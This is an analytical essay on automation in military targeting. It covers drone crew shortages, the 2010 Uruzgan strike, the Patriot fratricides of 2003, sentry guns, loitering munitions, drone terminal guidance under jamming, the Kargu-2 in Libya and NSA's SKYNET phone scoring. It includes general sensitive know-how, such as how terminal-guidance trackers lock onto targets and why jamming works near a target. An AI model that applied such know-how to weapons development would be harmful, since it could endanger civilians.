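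A 2008 study recommended ten pilots per patrol, but officials later admitted that even ten was probably too few because the study had left out some of the pilots' duties. Farrell (2016) told senators in *Unmanned Aerial Systems*, testimony for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that units had between seven and 8.5 pilots per patrol. Across 65 patrols, that left them roughly 100 to 200 pilots short of the recommended number. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that crews worked 12-hour days, with six days on and two off. During surges, they worked seven days on and one off.

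The Air Force needed about 300 new drone pilots a year but trained 180, according to its *Air Force moves to bring about RPA mission relief* (2015). It could not train more because the pilot shortage had led it to send so many potential instructors to fly combat missions. GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2015) found that the training squadrons had 63% of their planned staff. Incomplete training, like fatigue, makes a human operator a weaker safeguard, and in seven units whose records GAO examined, on average only 35% of pilots had completed the training for all their required missions. These units were not a representative sample, but pilots in all seven of GAO's Air Force focus groups said that shortages kept them from training.

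The Air Force responded to the pilot shortage with higher pay, reservists and contractors. *Expanding Contracting* (Black, 2015) reported that the Pentagon had announced ten Reaper patrols flown by contractors, for surveillance only. Laura Dickinson, a specialist in military outsourcing, warned that if there were too many contractors, the ban on their making targeting decisions could become meaningless. In 2020, GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* still found too few pilots and sensor operators.

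### What software could fly

The shortage of pilots gave the Air Force good reason to automate flying. An early attempt was equipment that let one pilot control several Predators at once, but the military news site StrategyPage reported in *Attrition* (2008) that pilots could rarely manage more than two. This is unsurprising, since a pilot can monitor several aircraft on their way to an area but can't handle several strikes at once.

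By 2015 software could do much of the flying. A crew could have the autopilot follow a series of waypoints or hold a heading, height or speed. If the satellite link failed, the aircraft flew a preset emergency route. The Army's Gray Eagle, a relative of the Predator, took off and landed automatically, while Air Force pilots still landed Predators and Reapers by hand. In April 2015 the X-47B, an experimental Navy jet that carried no weapons, became the first drone to refuel in mid-air by itself, with software guiding its probe into the tanker's hose.

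With automatic flight, a crew could lose an aircraft by misunderstanding which automatic function was in control. On 8 March 2016 a software fault froze the controls of a Predator just as the satellite link dropped. The crew in Nevada switched to a second set of controls, where the throttle was at idle and the airspeed-hold function was on. The link came back, but after about five seconds the half that carried data from the aircraft failed again. Seeing no data, the crew assumed that the whole link was dead and that the Predator was flying its emergency route, but it was still receiving commands from their controls. The airspeed-hold function worked as designed. An investigator concluded in the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2017) that, with the engine idling, the Predator could maintain its speed only by descending, and it did so until it hit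 the ground.

None of this software chose a target or decided to fire. Even the Hellfire missile flew to a spot that a person marked with a laser, unlike later drones that steer themselves onto a target. Automating flight could not reduce staff much, because only 14 of the 212 people behind a patrol were pilots. Many more watched and analysed video, so the Air Force could have cut more staff by automating that work. Drones and other aircraft were recording nearly half a million hours of video a year.

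### The Uruzgan strike

In February 2010 a Predator crew helped bring about an attack on three vehicles full of civilians in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan. People made every judgement in the case, and the records show what most of them said. *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011) reproduces the crew's conversations, which the Los Angeles Times obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* (Holder, 2021) notes that a decade later this was still the only armed drone operation the public could study in such detail.

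At three in the morning on 21 February, American special forces and 30 Afghan soldiers and police landed near the village of Khod to look for a Taliban bomb factory. They intercepted radio messages calling fighters together for an attack. A few miles to the north, the crew of an American gunship had spotted vehicles driving towards the village. When the gunship left to refuel shortly after half past five, only the Predator crew at Creech was still watching the vehicles for the ground commander. The passengers were Hazaras, an ethnic group the Taliban had persecuted, and they were travelling together in the dark for safety.

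*Under Afghan Skies (3)*, a Geographical Imaginations essay based on the investigation's records, lets readers compare the analysts' reports with what the crew passed on.

| Time | What the analysts in Florida reported | What the crew told the ground controller |
|---|---|---|
| 5:34 | A possible weapon | A possible rifle |
| 5:36 to 5:38 | One child, then two children | Two "possible children" |
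| 5:40 | A man helping a child into a vehicle | "Potential use of human shields", after the crew thought they saw a scuffle |
| 7:10 | The vehicles were leaving the area and were too far from the troops to be outflanking them | Nothing about this assessment |
| After 7:30 | 21 men, no women and two possible children, later changed to one adolescent | The same, with the children described as in their "early teens" before the change |

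The crew readily passed on signs of danger but played down or withheld signs of innocence. The pilot complained that the analysts were quick to report children but slow to report rifles. When the crew could see no weapons, they assumed the men had hidden them under their clothes or left them in the vehicles. When the passengers stopped to pray at dawn, the crew took this as a sign that they were Taliban. The analysts also made mistakes, missing the women and agreeing with the crew about rifles that did not exist.

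At about ten to seven, two American jets roared over the area and the vehicles turned west, away from Khod. This should have counted in the passengers' favour, but the controller and the crew began to discuss whether the supposed fighters were fleeing or going round to attack from the side. The analysts had an answer, but the coordinator replied that it was too soon to tell, and the pilot did not pass it on. The pilot told investigators that assuming an attack was the "most conservative call", because it was the safest for the troops. That is a serious argument when soldiers may be about to come under fire. But by this reasoning, any uncertainty about the vehicles would be a reason to keep them as a target, whichever way they drove.

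The request also became more urgent as it passed between units. The commander had asked for helicopters in case a fight began, but by the time the request reached the helicopter crews, they thought the troops were already fighting.

Shortly after eight, a military lawyer at the special forces headquarters in Kandahar saw neither a hostile act nor hostile intent in the same video. A colleague measured the vehicles' distance from the troops at 12.8 kilometres. The officers agreed that helicopters should stop the vehicles and search them, if possible without firing. The ground commander never heard of this plan. To speak to the commander, headquarters would have had to send a chat message to the Predator crew, who would have radioed the controller, who would have asked the commander to switch on a satellite phone. Meanwhile, a colonel at another headquarters was pressing Kandahar for a strike.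 The colonel believed the vehicles were still heading for Khod and had not checked a map.

Under Thompson's procedure, a lawyer and a general would have considered the strike, but this one needed neither because the ground commander treated it as self-defence. American rules allowed force against an imminent threat, and since 2005 they had specified that imminent did not necessarily mean immediate. The commander, who had heard reports of another group of fighters coming from the south, thought the vehicles could arrive in 15 to 20 minutes, while the helicopter crews estimated two to three hours.

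At 8:46 two helicopters fired missiles and rockets at the vehicles on the commander's authority. They stopped when their crews noticed brightly coloured clothing, which suggested women and children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). The Predator did not fire. A member of the investigating team said the vehicles were about 5.5 kilometres from Khod when first seen and 15 when hit, while Holder puts the final distance at 21. American investigators counted 15 or 16 dead, while village elders named 23. Another 12 people were wounded. Nobody found weapons in the wreckage.

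Major General Timothy McHale, who led the main investigation, blamed the crew's "inaccurate and unprofessional" reporting, ineffective command posts, the commander's decision and vague terms such as "military-age males". He wanted the forces to drop that term because it encouraged them to see every man as a fighter. Brigadier General Robert Otto, who investigated the crew for the Air Force, thought McHale had exaggerated the crew's part. Holder thinks later accounts exaggerate it too. The transcript records everything the crew said but only what others said to them by radio, so readers easily conclude that the crew alone caused the disaster.

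The events at Kandahar support Otto and Holder. The analysts and the lawyer had reached conclusions that could have prevented the strike, but their only quick route to the commander was through a crew who had already made up their minds. The crew's conduct still mattered a great deal, because they controlled that route.

*The Compliance Trap* offers a further explanation. The rules of engagement required evidence of a threat, so the crew and the controller looked for weapons, adult men and tactical movement. Once they believed they had found all three, they had no reason to ask whether the passengers might be civilians. Holder admits that one case cannot show how common this is, but notes that the investigators treated most of this reasoning as normal.

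General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the forces in Afghanistan, apologised to the Afghan people and ordered new training. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) reports that he issued letters of reprimand to four officers, including battalion and brigade leaders, and milder letters of admonishment to two junior officers. Such a reprimand usually ends an officer's career, but it is administrative rather than criminal. McHale had found no breach of the law of war or the rules of engagement.

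## Weapons that detect and attack without a person firing them

People misidentified the vehicles in Uruzgan and had about three hours to correct the mistake. Other weapons of the period used software to identify targets, and a few fired without a person's approval. Most of these protected ships, bases and tanks against missiles, which arrive too fast for operators to confer by radio. Some could search for radar stations, armoured vehicles or people on foot. Since 2015, small cameras and computers have given cheap drones a limited form of this ability.

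### From a sensor signal to a shot

A weapon that attacks by itself first detects a signal with a sensor, such as a radar echo, a radio emission or a warm patch in a thermal image. Its computer compares the signal with a stored description of a target, such as a range of speeds, a radar frequency or the outline of a ship. If the two match, the computer tracks the object and predicts its path. A firing rule then sets the conditions for an attack, for example that the object is on course to hit the ship the weapon protects. The designers may also let a person veto the attack, either by making the weapon wait for approval or by letting a supervisor stop it.

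The weapon's computer checks only whether some of an object's measurements fall within set limits, and a friendly jet descending at a certain angle may fall within the limits for a missile. Engineers can tighten the limits, but the weapon will then fail to respond to some real missiles. They have to make this trade-off before the battle, so the people who set the limits years earlier may have more influence over a shot than the crew on duty.

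*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), traces automatic air defence systems to the Second World War and finds them in at least 89 countries.

### Guns and missiles that defend ships and bases

The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that protects a ship against missiles that have got past the ship's other defences. According to SIPRI, its computer checks whether an object on the radar is coming closer, whether the object's present path leads to the ship, and how fast it is moving. The gun ignores anything too slow or too fast, and the crew can change these speed limits by hand. When several objects qualify, guns of this type generally shoot first at the most immediate threat.

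The crew can run the Phalanx in manual or automatic mode. In manual mode, the computer identifies a threat and recommends firing, and an operator fires the gun. In automatic mode, the computer performs every step, from searching for targets to checking that they have been destroyed. The U.S. Navy calls the Phalanx the only gun of its kind in service that performs all these steps by itself.

The argument for automatic mode is that crews have little time to react. A missile just below the speed of sound covers about 300 metres a second, so a crew that detects one at six kilometres has 20 seconds before it hits. A supervisor can stop the gun, but has little to base that decision on except the radar data the gun uses. Guns of this type also usually lack "identification friend or foe" (IFF), a radio device that sends a coded signal to an aircraft and waits for a coded reply. IFF can only confirm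 a friend, because an aircraft that does not reply may be an enemy or a friend with a broken radio.

Much of the Phalanx's safety comes from where it is used, since few harmless objects fly straight at a warship at missile speed. The ship version can also fire at fast boats, but the version for land bases fires only at objects in the air, apparently because a mistake on land is more likely to hit bystanders.

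An active protection system on a tank detects an incoming anti-tank missile or rocket and fires a countermeasure at it just before it hits. The crew can switch the system off but has no time to veto individual shots. A system that takes 300 milliseconds to react can stop a typical missile only if the enemy launches it from at least 400 metres away, while one that reacts in half a millisecond can stop a missile launched from ten metres. SIPRI found seven models in use. Israel reported far fewer losses of armoured vehicles in Gaza in 2014, when its tanks carried an active protection system, than in Lebanon in 2006.

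The American Patriot, which launches missiles from trucks at aircraft and ballistic missiles, has a much longer range than these weapons. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* explains that the Patriot's radar feeds a computer, which calculates where an interceptor can meet the target. The interceptor flies towards that point, receives corrections by radio and uses its own radar on its final approach. The Patriot needs an operator's authorisation to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

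In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who worked with the Patriot for more than 35 years, traces the logic of its automatic mode to Safeguard. Safeguard was a 1970s defence system designed to shoot down nuclear warheads at the edge of space, and in a nuclear war the risk of a mistaken shot hardly mattered. The Patriot operated lower down, where friendly aircraft also flew, and its software was "brittle", meaning it handled unusual or ambiguous cases badly.

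When the Army fielded the Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. Crews began using it in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraq's ballistic missiles were too fast for operators to approve each shot. The Army concluded that automatic mode worked, then reduced its crews' training and experience. In a 1992 paper, Hawley warned of trouble. A member of the team that investigated the 2003 accidents later said that Hawley had predicted everything that happened.

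### The Patriot losses of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews were assigned to shoot down ballistic missiles, not aircraft. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. In less than two weeks, Patriots shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. It had just begun to descend from about 18,000 feet when the Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the Patriot crew saw a symbol on their screen indicating a missile coming directly at them, and that their IFF query brought no reply. They had about one minute to decide. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado instantly.

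Almost every safeguard had failed before that minute began. The computer's description of an anti-radiation missile covered models worldwide, and the British board of inquiry thought the Army should have narrowed it to the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's IFF had probably lost power without warning in the cockpit. The Patriot could also have queried the aircraft with a simpler code that all coalition aircraft used, but the battery did not have it loaded. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air traffic. If they had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it, but they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

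US Central Command attributed the misidentification more narrowly to the failed IFF, found no negligence and disciplined nobody, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Some IFF radios are bound to fail in a war with tens of thousands of flights, so a procedure that can treat one broken radio as confirmation of an attack is a much larger problem than the radio.

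The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18 flying near Karbala on 2 April. This time the software reported a ballistic missile. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises Central Command's findings that one battery reported the missile, the air defence headquarters made the same mistake, and then a second battery nearer the front did too. Each report increased confidence in the others. The headquarters ordered two missiles fired, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

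The agreement between the two batteries may have been very weak evidence of a real missile. Ding (2024) explains in *Machine Failing* that when Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce a "ghost track", the path of a ballistic missile that did not exist. A single fault could therefore have produced both reports.

Hawley also gives a different account of how the incident ended. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any shot, so they had crews keep their launchers on standby while the software stayed in automatic mode. When the false track appeared, the officer directing the battle at headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer only wanted to prepare, but because the software was still in automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor flew to where the ballistic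 missile should have been, switched on its seeker and found the F/A-18.

Central Command said the officer gave an order to launch. In Hawley's version, the order caused a launch whatever the officer meant. His version is more worrying because it means that the extra human check commanders added after the first accident triggered the second, as the person in charge either did not know or did not remember what the switch would do. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for failing to stop the missile in flight. Hawley considered this unfair because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. Central Command eventually said that no disciplinary action was warranted.

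Between these two losses, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the radar for an enemy system and destroyed it with a missile, but nobody was hurt. Ding includes this incident and counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, or 25%. Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) counts two in 11, or 18%. The lower figure better measures the Patriot's mistaken shots, because the Patriot did not fire at the F-16.

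The other nine engagements were against real ballistic missiles, none of which did any damage. The Defense Science Board (2005) judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. It also noted that the coalition flew 41,000 sorties past some 60 Patriot units, so the radars may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If there were two million observations and the software mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile once in a million, it would raise two false alarms. With only nine real missiles, two of its 11 targets would then be friendly aircraft, as actually happened. Software can therefore classify almost every observation correctly and still aim a large share of its shots at friendly aircraft, if real targets are rare enough.

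Operational tests had already shown that the Patriot misclassified aircraft, but upgrades had not fully corrected the fault and the training did not cover it. The Army's inquiry called the Patriot "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with so little training. Ding traces the problem to the way the Army and the manufacturer, Raytheon, developed the software. They fixed the requirements at the start and tested how operators coped only at the end, when it was too late to change the basic design. Both explanations are probably right, but better training could have given only limited help to a crew with one minute to decide, a misleading symbol and no reply from the aircraft.

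The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control. The Air Force went further and took away the Patriot crews' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. Waiting for permission would have left too little time to stop many ballistic missiles, but Iraq fired no more missiles that the Patriots had to stop.

Giving people more control does not help if they cannot read the display. On 3 July 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship in the Gulf, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's combat system, Aegis, had an automatic mode, but the crew made the decision to fire. Aegis correctly showed that the airliner was climbing, while the crew reported that it was descending to attack. Ding notes that the display did not show how fast an aircraft was gaining or losing height. Operators had to calculate this from readings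 taken at different times, with about four minutes between the first radar contact and the decision to fire. In the 1970s an engineer who had served in Vietnam had argued unsuccessfully for an indicator that would show this rate.

### South Korea's sentry guns

A sentry gun uses ordinary and thermal cameras to detect people on a strip of ground by their body heat and movement. SIPRI identified only three models, two from South Korea and one from Israel.

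Samsung completed the SGR-A1 gun in 2006. When its software detected someone, it reportedly alerted an operator, who took over, spoke to the person through the gun's audio equipment and decided whether to shoot. Each gun needed at least two people, an operator and a commander. The gun could reportedly also recognise raised arms as a sign of surrender, though a wounded person may be unable to raise both arms.

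DODAAM's Super aEgis II followed in 2010. DODAAM says it can detect a person at three kilometres by day and 2.2 kilometres at night. The original design carried out the whole sequence by itself, including a spoken warning. Customers worried that it would make mistakes, so DODAAM added safeguards and three modes. An operator can unlock the gun with a password and fire it, supervise it while it fires by itself, or let it fire unsupervised. In 2015 DODAAM said all its customers used the first mode.

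The human approval that customers relied on was therefore a setting that an army could change without altering the gun's appearance. An outside inspector would struggle to prove which mode the gun had been in on a particular night. The software also could not tell soldiers from civilians. Some lawyers conclude that firing without approval would always be unlawful. Others think it could be lawful where nobody expects civilians and the circumstances justify force, usually citing the Demilitarized Zone between North and South Korea.

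SIPRI found that South Korea had never fielded the guns in the Korean demilitarized zone, where the 1953 armistice prohibits such weapons. They are still widely thought to guard it, and a 2010 headline in the American military newspaper Stars and Stripes placed them there. The South Korean army tried the SGR-A1 in Iraq and Afghanistan and had retired it by 2017. The Super aEgis II reportedly went to Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, where it guarded air bases and other important sites.

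### Harpy, Harop and Brimstone

Unlike sentry guns and ship defences, which wait for targets to approach, Israel's Harpy loitering munition searches for them. Israel developed it after its 1982 war in Lebanon, where destroying enemy air defences had been an important part of the fighting.

Before launching a Harpy, the crew program it with an area to search and may rank the types of target they want. The Harpy flies to the area, switches on a sensor that picks up radar signals and compares them with its stored descriptions. If it finds a match, it dives onto the transmitter. If it can't find its preferred type of target, it looks for the next on the list. A radar crew can escape an ordinary anti-radiation missile by switching off for a few minutes, but a newer version of the Harpy, the Harpy NG, can circle for nine hours. Keeping the radar off that long would disable the air defence, so the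 Harpy can succeed even if it hits nothing.

The people who launch a Harpy choose the area, the time and the kinds of radar to attack, and the software chooses the individual radar. The radar's signal doesn't show what is near the transmitter, such as a school bus that has stopped beside it. Before launch, the crew have to consider what might be near a radar during a flight that may last hours.

The Harop, a later design based on the Harpy, adds cameras and a radio link. An operator can watch the target and call off the attack until a few seconds before impact, then send the Harop back to circling or destroy it in the air. Like the Harpy, the Harop also has an autonomous mode, apparently reserved for attacks on radars. Watts and Bode list both weapons as anti-radiation systems in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue*.

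In April 2016 Azerbaijan used Harops, reportedly with an operator in control, against six Armenian targets in Nagorno-Karabakh, including artillery, air defences and a bus full of volunteers. Human judgement mattered in the attack on the bus because a bus carrying fighters looks like any other from above, so somebody had to decide from other information who was inside.

Britain's Dual-Mode Brimstone, a missile that aircraft fire at armoured vehicles, could choose its own target. A crew could assign it an area instead of a particular tank. The missile's radar made a detailed image of whatever it found there, and its software reportedly rejected cars, buses and buildings. Missiles fired together could coordinate to avoid all hitting the same vehicle. Nobody could approve the individual targets in this mode, but a crew could instead guide the missile with a laser.

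Few armed forces wanted such weapons. SIPRI found only four loitering munitions in service that could find and attack a target by themselves, all of them Israeli. The United States, Britain and Germany had cancelled similar projects because of cost, technical problems and controversy over letting software choose targets. The US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to have a weapon that it could not control at all times.

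### Jamming and the last part of the flight

Armed forces lost much of that reluctance during the war in Ukraine, because jamming took away the control they had wanted to keep. Both sides rely on small drones that an operator flies into a target using live video. Jammers drown out the video and the operator's commands by transmitting noise on the same frequencies.

Jamming works best close to the target, where losing the operator's signal does the most harm. In open air, the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. If a drone is ten kilometres from its operator and 200 metres from a jammer beside the target, the jammer is 50 times closer. At equal power, its signal is 2,500 times stronger at the drone than the operator's. Hills, buildings and trees also block the operator's signal as the drone descends. An operator may therefore fly a drone all the way to a tank and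 lose contact with it in the last few seconds.

One solution is to trail a fibre-optic cable, as some ground robots could in 2011, but a cable adds weight and can snag or break. The other solution is terminal guidance by an on-board computer. It works roughly as follows:

1. The operator flies the drone by video until the target is in view.
2. The operator marks the target on the screen, and the computer stores the way it looks.
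3. In each new picture, the computer searches for the patch that most resembles the stored one, many times a second.
4. The computer steers the drone to keep that patch in the centre of the picture until the drone hits it.

A simple tracker follows a truck as a pattern of light and dark, without needing to recognise it as a truck. It may lose the pattern in smoke or switch to something similar nearby. More advanced software has been trained on many pictures to recognise vehicles, so it can find the truck again after it passes behind a tree.

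With this kind of guidance, a person still chooses the target at the second step but cannot change that choice afterwards. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour needs 18 seconds to cover the last 500 metres. If the truck pulls up beside a group of civilians in that time and the link has failed, nobody can stop the attack. A Predator crew could steer a Hellfire away from its target until the last second or two.

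In March 2025 Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, estimated that guidance software raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. In 2024 an official at Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology programme, had also expected a hit rate of about 80% with software, but estimated that without it most units achieved 30–50% and new pilots around 10%. On these figures, software makes a drone from less than twice to eight times as likely to hit its target, depending on the pilot's skill and how heavily the enemy is jamming.

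Neither estimate comes from a controlled trial. A drone on which the operator has already locked a target has survived most of the journey, so comparing its hit rate with that of all drones launched would overstate the software's benefit. A large improvement is still plausible because the software directly addresses one of the main causes of failure.

Bondar reported that about 10,000 of the nearly two million drones Ukraine bought in 2024 had such software. In July 2025 the drone software company Auterion said it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits by the end of the year under a Pentagon contract, more than three times the number of such drones bought in 2024.

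### Finishing an attack and searching for a target

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that objections to one kind of military software often do not apply to another. It separates "last mile targeting", for drones that lose contact with their operators, from weapons that are autonomous for a whole engagement. The distinction depends on what the operator knows when handing over control. An operator who locks a drone onto a truck has seen that truck, while a crew that launches a Harpy may never have seen the radar it will destroy.

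| Weapon | What a person chooses | What software chooses | Last chance to stop the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, automatic mode | When to switch it on, and the speed limits | The object to shoot | During firing, if the supervisor is fast enough |
| Super aEgis II, as its customers used it | Whether to shoot a particular person | Whom to point out | When the operator fires |
| Drone with terminal guidance | The particular target | How to steer to it | When the radio link fails |
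| Harop under an operator's control | The particular target | How to follow it | A few seconds before impact |
| Harpy | The area, the time and the types of radar | The particular radar | Launch |
| Brimstone, when fired at an area | The area and the type of vehicle | The particular vehicle | Launch |

Under the American definitions of 2012, a drone that finishes an attack on a target its operator has marked is semi-autonomous, while the Harpy is autonomous. But a fairly small change in software can turn one into the other. Suppose a drone loses sight of the truck its operator marked and then finds two trucks on the road. If the software calls off the attack, the drone can attack only the target the operator chose. If it picks the truck that looks more like the first one, the software has selected the target. If it accepts any truck within a kilometre, it is searching for targets, even though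 a person marked one at the start.

Jamming also gives armed forces a reason to let drones search for targets themselves, since a drone that can do so does not need a link to its operator even to find its target. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, which it said could search for and select targets by itself using an on-board computer. Ukraine has examined parts from crashed drones, so it should know what hardware they carry, but it is harder to tell from wreckage how often Russian crews let the software choose the target.

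Recognising a vehicle in a camera picture is also less reliable than recognising a radar by its signal. Mud, nets and damage change a vehicle's appearance, both armies use some of the same Soviet models, and soldiers drive civilian cars. It is harder still to tell whether a person on foot is a fighter or a civilian. In 2017 SIPRI found that no weapon in service could recognise suspicious behaviour, and that the best software could identify that a person was running but not why. Image recognition has improved greatly since then, but a picture of someone running may not show why they are running.

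### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Many people believe that the first attack on people by a weapon that searches for its own targets took place in Libya in 2020. The weapon was the Kargu-2, a small Turkish loitering munition with four rotors. The belief comes from a March 2021 report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitored the arms embargo for the Security Council.

The panel wrote that as forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar retreated from the area around Tripoli, drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", along with other loitering munitions, hunted down and remotely attacked their supply convoys and troops. It said the autonomous systems had been programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, which it called a true "fire, forget and find" capability. Newspapers around the world soon reported that a robot might have killed people without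 a person ordering the attack.

The panel did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, or identify a particular attack in which the software had chosen the target. Its sentence about the convoys covers several kinds of weapon, including ordinary remotely piloted drones, and "remotely engaged" could describe an operator at a screen. The panel published photographs of the remains of a Kargu-2. They are good evidence that the weapon was in Libya, which was the important point for an arms embargo, but they cannot show which mode it was in.

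The manufacturer's statements do not settle the matter. *Slippery Slope* (2021), a report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, records STM's claim that the Kargu could "autonomously fire-and-forget through the entry of target coordinates". A weapon that flies to coordinates goes to a place that a person has chosen, as many guided bombs do, and does not have to find a target itself. PAX also reported that STM was adding artificial intelligence, including facial recognition, which suggests a weapon that could search for individual people. After the UN report attracted attention, STM's chief executive said that the Kargu could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. The company had a commercial interest in advertising autonomy before the controversy and in denying it afterwards.

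The panel's account fits three possible events: an operator flew the Kargu-2 into a target by video, an operator marked a target and the software finished the attack, or the software searched the area and selected a target without an operator. Only the third would make Libya the first known case of its kind. Flight records or crew testimony could show which happened, but the panel published neither.

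## Software that proposes targets

Software can choose the target of a strike even when the weapon has no autonomy. Suppose a program puts a man on a list of suspected fighters, an officer glances at the entry and approves it, and a pilot bombs the man's house. People approved and carried out the strike, but the program classified the man as a fighter, and perhaps nobody checked whether he was one. Decision-support systems like this are used before the aircraft takes off, whereas the dispute about the Kargu-2 in Libya concerns what a weapon did after launch.

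### Watching people without knowing their names

Around 2015, people did most of this work by eye. Drone crews and analysts watched a house or a person for days and built a "pattern of life": who slept there, when they left, what they drove and whom they met. If the analysts already knew whom they were watching, the pattern helped them choose a moment when that person was alone.

The CIA carried out signature strikes in Pakistan's border region, targeting people whose behavior fit a pattern even when it did not know their names. Analysts might treat people as fighters because armed men kept meeting at a compound that a militant group used. Such signs were often weak evidence, since many men there carried rifles and a person inside a compound might be a relative, a trader or a prisoner. The January 2015 strike killed two hostages, and American officials said they had seen no sign of them in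 hundreds of hours of surveillance beforehand.

Even when the inference was weak, a person had made it and could explain it to a lawyer or a commander. But a patrol supported by some 200 people could follow only a few suspects at a time. Phone records covered tens of millions of people, and by 2012 American intelligence was testing software that searched those records for suspicious behaviour.

### How SKYNET scored phones

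The software belonged to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the United States. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces 20 secret slides from June 2012 in which NSA staff explained how they used the software to look for al-Qaeda's couriers. Couriers carried messages for leaders who avoided phones, and the Americans had found Osama bin Laden in 2011 by following one.

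The input was metadata, which records when a phone made or received calls and which mobile towers it used, but not what anyone said. The staff analyzed records from about 55 million phones seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. For each phone they calculated 80 features, such as its average daily incoming calls and the number of different towers it used, which shows how much its owner travels. They were looking for phones whose owners behaved like couriers, not for phones that had called a known courier.

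The examples of courier behaviour came from seven phones that the NSA had linked to couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. Random Pakistani phones supplied the examples of ordinary behaviour, on the assumption that none belonged to a courier.

The staff first tried averaging the features of the couriers' phones into a single profile and measuring how closely each phone matched it. To find half the couriers this way, they would have had to flag at least 20% of ordinary phones. They did much better with a random forest, a set of many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a phone's features, and the phone's score depends on how many trees classify it as a courier's.

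To test the forest, the staff held back each of the seven phones in turn, trained the forest on the other six and checked whether it could pick out the missing one among 100,000 random phones. At a threshold that found half the couriers, the forest wrongly flagged 0.18% of ordinary phones, or about 180 of the 100,000. The staff then added phone numbers from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", which cut the rate to 0.008%, or about eight phones.

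These rates are much less certain than they look. With seven couriers, "half" means three or four phones. Holding phones back for testing was sound practice, but it could not make up for having so few. The staff also kept extra numbers only if their travel already looked "interesting", so the software partly learned to reproduce the analysts' suspicions. Patrick Ball, a data scientist who compiles statistics on human rights abuses, called the NSA's methods "ridiculously optimistic" because of how it trained the software, according to Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people*.

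The staff scored all 55 million phones and found that the NSA was already monitoring 21 of the top 500, which they took as a sign that their approach was promising. Among the phones that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore, the one with the highest score probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, a journalist for Al Jazeera. The slide labels him a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied. A reporter who travels to interview militants can leave much the same phone records as a courier.

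### One courier in 200

If the NSA had flagged every phone above the threshold in the first test, a false-alarm rate of 0.18% across 55 million phones would have put 99,000 ordinary phones on the list. The slides don't include an estimate of the number of couriers, but if 1,000 of the phones had belonged to couriers and the software had found half of them, the list would have contained 99,500 phones, of which 500, or about one in 200, belonged to couriers.

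The result depends heavily on both the false-alarm rate and the assumed number of couriers:

| False-alarm rate | Ordinary phones flagged | Couriers' share of the list if there are 1,000 | Couriers' share if there are 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18% | 99,000 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 0.008% | 4,400 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 90 |

Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. The Patriot's software had it too in 2003, because real missiles were so rare.

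A list in which one phone in 200 belongs to a courier would be a terrible basis for deciding whom to kill, but it might help analysts decide which phones to monitor. Picking phones at random would turn up one courier in 55,000, so the list would be about 275 times better.

None of the slides mentions a strike. Gorilla Radio Blog's *The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* (2016), a repost of an article from the technology site Ars Technica, links the program to possible killings in its title, but its text leaves open whether the software aided or replaced human judgement. A second NSA presentation, ACLU's *SKYNET* (2015), lists "analytic triage" after the automated search, which suggests that analysts sorted the results. The slides also measure success by how many high-scoring phones the NSA was already monitoring. The NSA therefore most likely used the scores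 to choose phones for surveillance. Monitoring a phone could later help the NSA locate someone for a strike, but the slides do not show that this happened.

### Project Maven

The armed forces had an even larger backlog of video, because drones recorded far more than analysts could watch. In 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven to have software look through the video first. People marked the objects of interest in many hours of footage, and engineers trained the software until its marks largely agreed with the human ones. It could then draw a box around a vehicle or a person in new footage for an analyst to check.

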